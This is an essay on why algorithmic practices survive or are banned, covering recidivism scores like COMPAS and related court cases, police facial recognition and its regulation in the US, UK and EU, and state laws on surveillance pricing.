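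The volunteers had an easier job than a judge. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) noted in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* that Dressel and Farid gave the volunteers only the most useful facts and told them after every guess whether it was right. A judge reads long files full of irrelevant detail and may never learn what became of the defendant. When Lin and colleagues copied the original conditions, they got almost the same result. With three other datasets, the algorithms did better than people.

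When predicting violent crime in Broward County, people without feedback were right 60% of the time and COMPAS was right 89% of the time. That comparison overstates COMPAS's advantage, because only 11% of defendants had a new arrest for violence, so predicting that nobody would have one was also right 89% of the time. Ranking offenders by risk is a fairer test. Lin and colleagues gave people a fuller description of each offender in one state and asked them to estimate the risk. The half they rated riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to prison, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The half the LSI-R rated riskiest contained 74%.

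So the evidence supports risk scores in general better than it supports COMPAS. A county could probably get equally good forecasts from a short checklist that every defendant could read.

### What Wisconsin allowed

Eric Loomis was in a good position to challenge that secrecy. Wisconsin prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Probation staff prepared a sentencing report that included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high on all three risk scales. The judge refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, which suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend", and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

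Eric Loomis argued on three grounds that the use of a recidivism score violated his constitutional right to due process. In July 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*.

| Loomis's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| He could not check a secret formula, so he could not ensure that the court sentenced him on accurate information | He could check the 21 answers about his criminal history in the report, and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong |
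| A score built on group data denied him an individual sentence | A judge may use the score if other factors independently support the sentence |
| COMPAS took his sex into account | Men and women reoffend at different rates, so using sex makes the score more accurate, and Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on it |

The court did impose limits. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings:

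- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors;
- the score identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk people;
- some studies have asked whether such scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk;
- the comparison group is national, and nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- the developers designed COMPAS for decisions by prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

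These limits are hard to apply. The court upheld a sentence in which the judge had refused probation partly because of a high score, which means the score helped decide on prison. The warnings call for caution but include no guidance on how much to discount a score. They also depend on judges knowing what to do when told that a study has found a problem.

The score survived in large part because of sentencing law. The ordinary rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing, so the court did not have to ask whether COMPAS would pass the test for scientific evidence at a trial. A defendant who claims that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The trial judge also said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, which made it almost impossible to show that the score had mattered.

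Loomis could not have won just by showing that COMPAS was a weak predictor. The court cited evidence on both sides: a 2007 report to California's prison department that found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, a 2010 study that found the general score reliable, and ProPublica's analysis, published two months before the ruling. It declined to judge the science and included the doubts in the warnings. In 2017 the US Supreme Court refused to hear Loomis's appeal.

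### What Canada's statute required

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, made a similar complaint in Canada. The country's prison service used five psychological and statistical tools to judge his risk of reoffending and whether he was a psychopath. According to Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*, the results can affect an inmate's security level, parole hearings and escorted absences from prison. Developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and nobody had shown that they worked for Indigenous inmates.

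Ewert's constitutional claims failed, much as Loomis's had. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that he had to show that using the tools on Indigenous inmates had no rational connection to the government's aims. He also had no evidence that the tools overstated these inmates' risk.

But Canada's Corrections and Conditional Release Act requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate. Seven of the nine judges held that a test result counts as information. The service breached the Act by continuing to use the tools without checking them, although it had known for years that they might be culturally biased and could feasibly have done the research. Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were wrong about him or anyone else.

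The two dissenting judges thought Parliament meant only factual records, such as an inmate's age or the courses he had taken, and that the service only had to record test scores correctly. On their reading Ewert would have lost on every point, so the result depended on the meaning of one word in the statute.

Wisconsin had not validated COMPAS on its own population either. Its court required a warning to accompany the scores, while Canada's declared that the government had broken the law. The cases aren't perfectly matched, because the Wisconsin case concerned a sentence and the Canadian one prison management, and Canada's Act also requires the correctional service to respond to the needs of Indigenous people. Still, the difference in who had to prove what explains the two results better than any difference in accuracy, since the Canadian court never found that the tools were less accurate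 than COMPAS.

The practice survived even in Canada, where the court told the correctional service in its declaration to check its tools but did not order it to stop scoring people. According to the court's summary of *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), Ewert would still have to ask a court to review any particular decision that relied on the tools.

### What judges do with the scores

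Both courts assumed that scores influence decisions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by the economists Stevenson and Doleac (2019), studies how much they did in Virginia, which added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s. The guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison for people who scored below a cut-off, and judges were free to ignore the recommendation.

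People just below and just above the cut-off are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their sentences shows the effect of the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So judges paid attention to the recommendation, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one.

To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the change. Total imprisonment for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. Judges sent more high scorers and fewer low scorers to prison, which should have reduced crime if the scores gave them new information. But reoffending did not clearly fall, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

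Judges depart from risk scores partly because of age. Young people reoffend most, so youth raises a score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by 4. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that some apparent mistakes by judges are disagreements about the purpose of a sentence. Simulations that treat every such disagreement as an error will therefore exaggerate what an algorithm could achieve.

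The score did not detectably widen racial gaps in sentencing across the state, though the data could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. The gaps widened in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because judges were more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores. An audit of the software alone would miss this bias in how judges use the scores.

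Stevenson and Doleac (2024), the published version, reports no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. It also finds that if judges had followed the score strictly, fewer people would have been incarcerated, but young people would have received longer sentences.

Pennsylvania's judges seem to have gone further and ignored their tool altogether. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other officials, reports that they called the state's sentencing instrument "useless" and "boring". The state had adopted it despite public warnings that it would worsen racial bias. Interviews are weaker evidence than sentencing records, since judges may not want to admit that a score influenced them. But if judges do ignore the tool, it can't cause much of the harm critics feared or bring much of the benefit supporters promised.

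American states still differ on how much use of risk assessments they require at sentencing. When the Wisconsin court reviewed state rules in 2016, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment that came with a sentencing report, while Idaho required only that certain reports include reoffending rates for each risk level. An appendix by Stevenson and Doleac (2023) lists Alabama, Hawaii, Illinois, Nebraska and Oregon among the states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing.

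### Europe bans a narrower thing

The European Union's AI Act has a rule that resembles a ban on recidivism scores. Since February 2025 it has prohibited using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling them or on their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. For example, a police force could not have software list likely burglars from residents' ages, addresses and cars.

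The Act makes an exception for AI that supports a human assessment of whether a person was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, investigators who have bank records tying a suspect to a fraud could use software to help analyse those records.

The ban probably doesn't cover most recidivism scores, because it applies only to predictions based solely on profiling. A judge or probation officer who weighs a score alongside the case file, an interview and the offence itself is relying on more than a profile. The Act also classes tools that assess the risk of reoffending without relying solely on profiling as "high-risk" systems, which are lawful but must meet extra requirements. A paper checklist may not count as AI under the Act. The European position is therefore closer to Wisconsin's than the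 word "ban" suggests, since both depend on whether a person makes a real decision using other evidence.

The ban does cover forecasts about people who aren't suspected of anything, and the fairness explanation fits that well. A convicted person is scored because of something they did, whereas someone may be on a list of likely burglars only because of where they live.

Britain is outside the EU, so the Act does not bind its prisons or courts. Probation and prison staff in England and Wales have long used OASys, which combines statistical predictions with an officer's answers about a person's life. The Dutch probation service adopted OxRec, a tool that researchers developed from Swedish prison records. OxRec would have to meet the Act's terms, and its use of Swedish records raises the question Ewert asked in Canada, whether a tool works on people unlike those its developers studied.

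### Why the bias charge did not end the practice

Accuracy does not explain why COMPAS survived. It fell short of the threshold its own developer cited, and predictions based on two facts about a defendant were about as accurate. Fairness explains its survival only in part. Few people object to a score that counts past convictions, which seem earned. But COMPAS survived despite asking whether a defendant's parents went to prison, which is close to the clearest case of blaming people for something they could not control.

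The score probably survived mainly because it is advisory. Houston's ratings could get a teacher fired, and Robodebt's averages became debts unless people disproved them, but a judge with a COMPAS report still has to give her own reasons for the sentence. That answers some of the moral objection to letting machines decide, but it also hides the harm, because a defendant can rarely show that the score changed the sentence. The Wisconsin rule protects the score further, since a judge who names other factors that support the sentence complies with the law and makes the score's influence harder to detect.

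Judges also had little reason to oppose a tool they could ignore, and some reason to like it. Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders that could only raise the recommended maximum, yet sentences for that group fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from blame for leniency, since judges are blamed more for releasing someone dangerous than for jailing someone harmless. The tools also had early support from the Conference of Chief Justices, which represents the heads of the state courts and has more influence than any lobby for defendants. It endorsed sentencing based on research evidence in 2007, nine years before ProPublica's report.

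Human predictions also have a poor record. Stevenson and Doleac cite substantial evidence that they are racially biased, and a simulation in which an algorithm making bail decisions cut crime by up to 24% without adding to the jail population, though their Virginia results suggest that real gains would be much smaller. Still, showing that a score is biased does not show that a judge without one is less biased, and by Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, an accurate judge would also produce unequal error rates. ProPublica could count COMPAS's mistakes because Broward County recorded a score for each defendant, but nobody records judges' intuitions as numbers.

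Before trial, the usual alternative to a risk score is cash bail, which even the civil rights groups that opposed California's Proposition 25 disliked. Bail agents fought that measure because it threatened their business. A score that only gives judges more information doesn't threaten any group that has money, so nobody has an equally strong reason to fund a campaign against it.

American constitutional law gave the critics little help with race, because it generally prohibits only intentional discrimination and COMPAS does not ask a defendant's race. COMPAS does take sex into account. Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court refused to let statistics about young men's drinking justify different rules for men and women buying beer, but he brought no claim under the equal protection clause, the constitutional guarantee against discriminatory laws. Such a claim would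 be a good test of why these scores survive. The Wisconsin court accepted that including sex makes the forecast more accurate, so a ruling against including it would show the legal standard prevailing over accuracy, as it did when the Supreme Court refused to let an employer charge women more for their pensions because women live longer on average.

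## Does better accuracy lift a ban? Facial recognition

Facial recognition is a better test than recidivism scores of whether accuracy protects a practice from a ban, because it has improved a great deal while the scores have stayed only moderately accurate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, tests how often the software fails to find a person whose photograph is in a large database. The best software's failure rate fell from about 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018. In May 2019, San Francisco still became the first large American city to ban its own departments from using the technology, which suggests that accuracy alone doesn't decide which practices survive.

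### How the software compares faces

Facial recognition software uses a neural network, trained on labelled photographs, to turn a picture of a face into a list of numbers called a template. Pictures of the same person get similar templates. To compare two faces, the software calculates a similarity score from their templates and reports a match if the score passes a threshold that the operator sets. A higher threshold means fewer false matches between strangers but more misses, in which the software fails to link two pictures of the same person.

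Confirming someone's identity takes one comparison, but a search compares a face with everyone in the database, and each comparison could produce a false match. The formula in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) implies that the expected number of false matches is roughly the false match rate for one comparison multiplied by the number of people in the database. If the operator sets a threshold at which two strangers match once in a million comparisons, a search of a million people would produce about one false match on average.

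| Use | People compared with each face | False matches to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Passport gate | 1 | One per million impostors |
| Live camera with a watchlist | 10,000 | One per 100 passers-by |
| Search of a national database | 12 million | 12 per search |

A search can also widen the difference in error rates between groups. Suppose the software confuses two strangers from group A once in a million comparisons and two from group B five times in a million, and never confuses people from different groups. A custody database holds 100,000 people from group A and 300,000 from group B. Searching for an innocent person from group A produces 0.1 false matches on average, and searching for one from group B produces 1.5. The fivefold difference in the software's error rate becomes a fifteenfold difference in false matches because police have photographed three times as many people from group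 B. Some search algorithms don't follow this formula, so NIST measures them separately.

Detectives who search with a crime-scene picture often use no similarity threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, and a person looks through them. If the culprit isn't in the database, all 50 are innocent. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST's main study of accuracy by race and sex, reports that differences between groups in the software's false matches hardly matter in such searches. The outcome depends on the reviewer, and many people are poor at matching unfamiliar faces even without time pressure.

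### What the early tests found

The best-known early evidence of bias came from a different kind of software, which labels faces male or female. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products mislabeled up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In a follow-up the next year, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had sharply reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, but Amazon's product, which the first study had not tested, mislabeled 31%.

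Guessing a person's sex from one photograph is a different task from recognition, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Grother and colleagues complained that critics widely cited studies of sex classification as evidence about recognition, so they tested 189 recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good-quality photographs from immigration applications, the rates were highest for people born in East Asia and in West and East Africa, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. With American police photographs, they were highest for American Indians and elevated for Black and Asian people. Women had more false matches than men. Several Chinese algorithms had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training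 photographs explain part of the gap. Miss rates varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

Supporters of the technology concentrated on some of the most accurate search algorithms, whose demographic gaps in false matches were too small for NIST to detect. ITIF, a think tank that generally favours new technology, took this as proof in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) that the best software was neither racist nor sexist. The critics could reply that most of the algorithms did show large gaps, and that a police force might have bought any of them. Grother and colleagues advised owners to know their own algorithm, preferably by testing it on their own images.

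### Fewer misses since then

The headline results since 2019 mostly measure how often algorithms miss a match. In February 2023 the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a test with 12 million police photographs (Biometric Update, *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*). The Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% (ID Tech Wire, *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art*, 2024). In August 2026 Idemia came first in every police-photograph search test and made over 40% fewer errors on visa photographs than its 2025 entry (ID Tech Wire, *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests*, 2026).

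False matches are harder to get rid of than misses. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of results by group, better photography can prevent many misses, but false matches happen mainly because two people look alike, even in perfect pictures. NIST also warns that a search will magnify the differences between groups if the affected group is both in the database and among the people police search for.

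Operators can also choose to accept more errors. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested software that police used to search custody photographs. At one setting, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people and 5.5% for Black people. Police chiefs had raised the match threshold in 2024 to reduce bias, but they soon lowered it again because forces were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%, the Guardian reported in 2025. The Home Office says it has a replacement algorithm, which independent tests found to be highly accurate and unbiased, and that forces can start using it in 2027.

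### Cities write rules where there were none

When the San Francisco ban passed, American police generally needed no approval to run a facial recognition search, and no court had settled how the constitutional limits on searches applied. An insurance commissioner could test a retention model against a decades-old cost rule, but city councils had no equivalent rule for facial recognition, so they had to write their own.

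San Francisco's ordinance barred city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition on the grounds that it would worsen racial injustice and "threaten our ability to live free of continuous government monitoring". A more accurate algorithm might resolve the first objection, but it would make the second more serious.

Somerville in Massachusetts and Oakland and Berkeley in California followed in 2019, Boston in 2020 and Minneapolis in 2021. Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public. The early bans caused little disruption. San Francisco's police, for example, were not using the software when the city banned it.

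The bans also covered less than they seemed to, because a city can bind only its own staff. The Washington Post found in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked other police forces to run searches for them.

Some companies limited their own sales in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the software to American police until a federal law regulated it. These limits reduced the supply only slightly, because specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI kept selling to police.

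### Two older laws that reached private companies

Illinois already had a rule, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008 after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and customers feared what would happen to their prints. The act requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. Anyone whose data a company collects without consent can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people don't need to show any further harm.

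Facebook used face templates to suggest names for people in users' photographs. It settled a case under the Act for $650 million, and in 2021 it shut the feature down and deleted more than a billion templates. Clearview AI settled with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in 2022 and agreed not to sell its face database to most private companies in the United States, or to Illinois police for five years. Neither case depended on whether the software recognised people correctly, and Clearview would have lacked consent even if its product had been flawless. The Act exempts government agencies, however, so it gave Illinois residents no claim against police who searched for their faces.

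Large awards eventually led the legislature to reduce liability under the Act. In 2023 the state's highest court held that every scan was a separate violation. An employee who clocked in and out by fingerprint 250 days a year for five years would have 2,500 violations, worth $2.5 million even at the lower rate. In 2024 the legislature amended the Act so that repeated scans of one person by the same method count as one violation, but it kept the consent rule.

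The Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid under an even older and vaguer law, which gives it a general power to stop unfair business practices. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to alert staff to suspected shoplifters. After false matches, employees followed, searched or publicly accused some customers. In one five-day period, a single stored photograph produced more than 900 alerts at over 130 shops across the country. The system produced more false matches in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In December 2023, the company agreed to an order banning it for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance.

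Errors mattered more in the Rite Aid case than in the Illinois ones, but the Commission's complaint was largely that the company had not tested the software, checked the quality of its images or trained its staff. The order left other retailers free to use the technology if they took more care.

### New Orleans and Virginia change their minds

Homicides in New Orleans rose from about 120 in 2019 to 218 in 2021, and the mayor and the police wanted facial recognition back. After the city lifted part of its ban in 2022, the software did not help much at first. Politico reviewed 15 searches from the first year and found that nine produced no match and three of the other six matched the wrong person.

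The Washington Post reported in 2025 that police had been receiving live alerts from a private network of cameras that scanned passers-by, although the new ordinance allowed only searches for suspects in particular crimes. The police chief paused the alerts that year.

The 2% error limit in Virginia's 2022 law covers only how often software misses a wanted person who is in the database, so it doesn't protect against wrongful arrest. Software could find 98 out of 100 such people and still offer an innocent lookalike whenever the wanted person isn't there.

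Other parts of the law protect innocent people more directly. Police may not use the software to track people live in public, and a match does not count as probable cause for a warrant.

The accuracy condition can't explain why the legislature changed its mind. The best software had reached 99.8% accuracy in 2018, three years before the ban began, so legislators could have written the same condition in 2021. Rising crime and Clearview's lobbying are more likely causes, and the federal tests probably helped legislators justify the change.

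Crime isn't a complete explanation either. Homicides also roughly doubled in Portland and Minneapolis between 2019 and 2021, but *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, a Ban the Scan campaign page, still lists both cities as having bans, along with San Francisco and Boston. Rising crime seems to have made a reversal possible where officials already wanted one.

### Wrongful arrests in Detroit

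Robert Williams spent about 30 hours in custody in January 2020 for a watch theft he had nothing to do with. Detroit police had run a facial recognition search on a still from the shop's security video, and the results included an old driving licence photograph of Williams. Officers put that photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who picked Williams even though she had seen only the video.

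The line-up added little independent evidence to the software's match. The software had matched Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a witness who knew the thief only from the video was likely to choose him too. More accurate software might make this worse when the thief isn't in the database, since it would find a closer lookalike.

In June 2024 the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to change its procedures. Detroit officers may no longer arrest someone based on a facial recognition result alone, or use a result to set up a photo line-up without other evidence linking the person to the crime. The police must also review cases since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. The settlement did not ban searches or set an accuracy standard.

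Arrests like this have continued elsewhere. Ban the Scan's page lists an April 2026 ACLU report that counts more than a dozen, and *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) describes new ACLU lawsuits over arrests in Maryland and Florida. The known cases are few compared with the number of searches. Ban the Scan says New York police ran more than 22,000 searches between 2016 and 2019. Nobody knows how many errors never came to light, because suspects often don't learn that police used the software.

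### How British police kept live cameras

British courts already had a legal test in Article 8, which also decided the Dutch SyRI case. South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events from 2017 to 2019 and scanned some 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people who were not on a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had been near the cameras twice, once on a shopping street and once at a defence exhibition.

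Edward Bridges won on three grounds in 2020, according to the Court of Appeal's summary of the ruling, *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges)* (2020). Police officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras, so the use was not "in accordance with the law". The force's assessment of the risks to personal data wrongly assumed that nobody's Article 8 rights were affected. The force had also failed to make reasonable enquiries about whether the software was biased by race or sex, as British equality law requires. Like the Canadian prison service in *Ewert*, the police lost on this ground because they had not checked, though the judges noted that there was no clear evidence of bias.

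Bridges lost the argument that mattered most to people who object to mass scanning. The court held that using the cameras was proportionate, because the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor. Hundreds of thousands of others had also each lost a little privacy, but the court refused to add those losses together. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) recounts that the court called the question one of judgment, "not multiplication". That reasoning follows naturally from a test that starts with one person's rights, but a campaigner who thinks the harm of surveillance lies in its scale will find it hard to accept.

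After *Bridges*, British police could keep using live facial recognition if they wrote better rules. In February 2024, Metropolitan Police officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge after the software matched him to his brother, who was on a watchlist. The officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He sued with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

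The force began reviewing its policy within weeks of the stop and replaced it in September 2024. Police may now use live facial recognition only to cover crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, or to act on specific intelligence that a wanted person will be at a location. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across that ranks in the worst quarter of its district for its crime rate or for how fast crime is rising. The force divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons to compare areas. The software deletes a passer-by's facial template immediately unless it issues an alert.

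Thompson settled his claim over the old policy for money, and in April 2026 the High Court upheld the new one. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the judges stressed that they were not judging the merits of the technology. They also refused to admit a mathematician's evidence about how much of London the policy covered. Thompson and Carlo had narrowed the case by accepting that live facial recognition could be lawful and by not arguing that its use was disproportionate. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) considers the questions this framing left open, including permanent cameras, which the judges declined to discuss.

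London already has cameras of roughly that kind. In a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, police mounted them on lamp posts and other street fixtures. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people walked past and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. The Home Office reports that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier, but without a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, that figure is weak evidence of the cameras' effect.

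Police plan to use them in the West End and Soho. In November 2026 they also began a six-month trial in which 100 officers can identify people on the spot with their phones, according to Privacy International (2026), a campaign group. The government's planned law would require police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence, so officers would scan an area only if they believed wanted people could be there. The new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules.

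### Europe bans live scanning, with exceptions

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, however accurate it is, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to find suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

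Each use needs approval from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Police can rely on the exceptions only if their country has passed a law that allows them. Separate rules permit searches of recorded footage with safeguards, much as the Act's ban on crime prediction leaves most recidivism scores lawful.

How much the ban forbids therefore depends on national governments. In *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*, McConvey (2026) reported in October that Italy had begun using live facial recognition and that the EU's rights agency was monitoring such uses across Europe. In practice, the European ban may work like a licensing system with demanding conditions. Police forces in the EU have to find a permitted purpose for each use, while those in Britain have to stay within their own policies.

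The Act also forbids building a face database by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet, as Clearview did. This ban has no exception for accurate software.

### Federal agents and American streets

American city bans don't bind federal agents. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the border agency use an app called Mobile Fortify on the street. An officer points a phone at someone, and the app searches government databases and returns the person's details and any deportation order against them. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that the app has made mistakes and that officers have used it on American citizens.

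ICE plans to give a second app, which would search hundreds of millions of images, to possibly more than a thousand local police agencies. An ACLU lawyer objected that the app is known to produce false matches and, on a point unrelated to accuracy, that the system would keep people's data for 15 years. *ICE builds nationwide ERO intelligence layer around biometric targeting operations* (Kimery, 2026) reports that ICE separately plans to spend more than $100 million on a network of analysts who handle identity queries.

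Democrats in Congress reintroduced a bill in September 2026 that would bar federal agencies from using any biometric surveillance system unless Congress explicitly authorised it (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Mills reports that states would also have to pass matching bans to qualify for certain federal grants. All five sponsors named in the coverage are Democrats, so the bill has little chance without a change in Congress or Republican support.

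### Why accuracy didn't settle it

The order of events doesn't fit the accuracy explanation. Misses fell most before the first bans, and when Virginia allowed the software again, it set a condition that the best products had already met before the ban. San Francisco, Boston, Portland and Minneapolis have kept their bans even as the software has continued to improve.

Better accuracy also does not answer the objection to mass identification. The more accurate a network of cameras is, the more completely police can list the people who attended a protest or visited a clinic. Critics who emphasised bias chose an argument that was easy to explain and backed by strong evidence, but vendors could fix much of the problem. The follow-up to *Gender Shades* shows that companies did so within about a year.

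The laws already in place explain more of the pattern, partly because there were so few of them. Police in American cities could use the software until someone stopped them. Where city councils stopped them, the councils could later change their ordinances by an ordinary vote, as New Orleans did. Where an older law applied, its requirements mattered more than the quality of the software. Illinois required consent, which police or companies would still need however accurate the software was. The Article 8 test required clear limits, which the Metropolitan Police could write in a few months.

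The fairness explanation helps explain the details of the new rules. Virginia, New Orleans and the EU all accept searches for a suspect in a known crime more readily than scanning everyone who walks past, and most people would probably make the same distinction. Britain fits less well, since its police scan crowds openly and ministers report strong public support. Police there publicise arrests of wanted sex offenders, and most passers-by never notice any harm.

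Police also gained influence once they had used the software and wanted to keep it, as the theory of concentrated interests would predict. San Francisco's officers had no working system to defend in 2019. By 2026 the Metropolitan Police had used live facial recognition for years, and its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued that policing would fail if it couldn't use technology to keep pace with criminals (Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026)).

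## Do the explanations fit other cases? Shop prices, rents and health claims

Older law constrained price optimization much more than police use of facial recognition, and the practices in three newer disputes also differ in how much older law constrained them. Shops and apps use personal data to charge customers different prices for the same product, and no general law requires shops to base their prices on costs. Software recommends rents to landlords who compete with one another, although price-fixing has been illegal in the United States since 1890. Health insurers use software to help decide which treatments to refuse, often in states that already required a clinician to make that decision.

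Each explanation predicts something about each dispute.

| | Shop prices | Rents | Health claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited law | Lawful until legislatures write a new rule | Courts can stop joint pricing under the old ban on price-fixing | Software may help clinicians but not replace them |
| Predictive accuracy | Survives if it predicts well what people will pay | Survives if it predicts well what tenants will pay | Survives if its refusals are usually right |
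| Fairness and blame | Bans on charging people more because they are desperate, but ordinary discounts stay | Bans, because tenants did nothing to deserve a higher rent | Limits on refusing one patient care because of statistics about others |
| Organised interests | Retailers defeat or weaken most bans | Landlords beat scattered tenants | Insurers and doctors, both well organised, reach a compromise |

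The outcomes of these cases are already known, which makes them easier to predict. To limit that advantage, this section applies each explanation as it worked in insurance, sentencing and policing, even where the resulting prediction is clearly wrong.

### Personalised prices in shops

Critics call this practice "surveillance pricing", while retailers prefer "personalized pricing". The FTC began a study of it in 2024, and its staff published early findings in January 2025. In one of the staff's hypothetical examples, a new parent sees more expensive baby thermometers because of when he shops or because he chose fast delivery. Hepner (2026), a lawyer who campaigns for bans, repeated the example to a Senate subcommittee in August 2026 in *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner*. The FTC ended the study shortly after President Trump took office, so there is little official evidence of how common the practice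 is.

Some of the best public evidence came from Consumer Reports, which found that users of the grocery app Instacart paid different prices for the same product from the same shop at the same time. The gaps reached 23% on some products and could cost a family more than $1,200 a year. Instacart soon ended these price tests, although it still lets shops and food brands test promotions on customers. It objected that critics had confused price tests with surveillance pricing. Hepner concedes this is partly true, because a ban on using personal data would not stop companies showing random prices to random people. Public anger therefore ended a practice that most of the later bans might not have covered.

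Existing law gave critics little help. An Insurance Journal columnist describes a cable television company that raises his fee every year and backs down when his wife calls to complain. This is ordinary in cable television, but Maryland's regulator treats it as illegal in insurance.

Consumer protection law forbids deception, and Hepner describes how lawyers have tried to stretch it to cover pricing practices. In 2022 seven California district attorneys sued Target, alleging that its app raised some prices by as much as $100 when a customer came near a store and was less likely to go elsewhere. Target settled, so no court decided whether that was legal. Hepner thinks the explicit insurance rule against price optimization helped push Farmers Insurance to settle its case. Passengers suing JetBlue over personalised fares face a 1978 act that protects the company by stopping states from regulating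 airline prices.

New York's legislature started by requiring disclosure. Since November 2025, businesses there have had to tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price. Disclosure gave opponents information they could use, as the notices that told drivers about their credit scores had done. A class action against The Washington Post over its subscription prices grew out of the New York law.

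Bans followed in 2026, with mixed results:

- Maryland passed the first, which took effect in October and covers only food retailers and delivery services. BCLP's *Maryland gets crabby with surveillance pricing* lists exceptions for loyalty prices, promotions, subscriptions and customers who consent to the use of their data.
- Connecticut's legislature passed a bill covering all retailers. It requires a label on any price that an automated system raised using personal data, according to MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way*.
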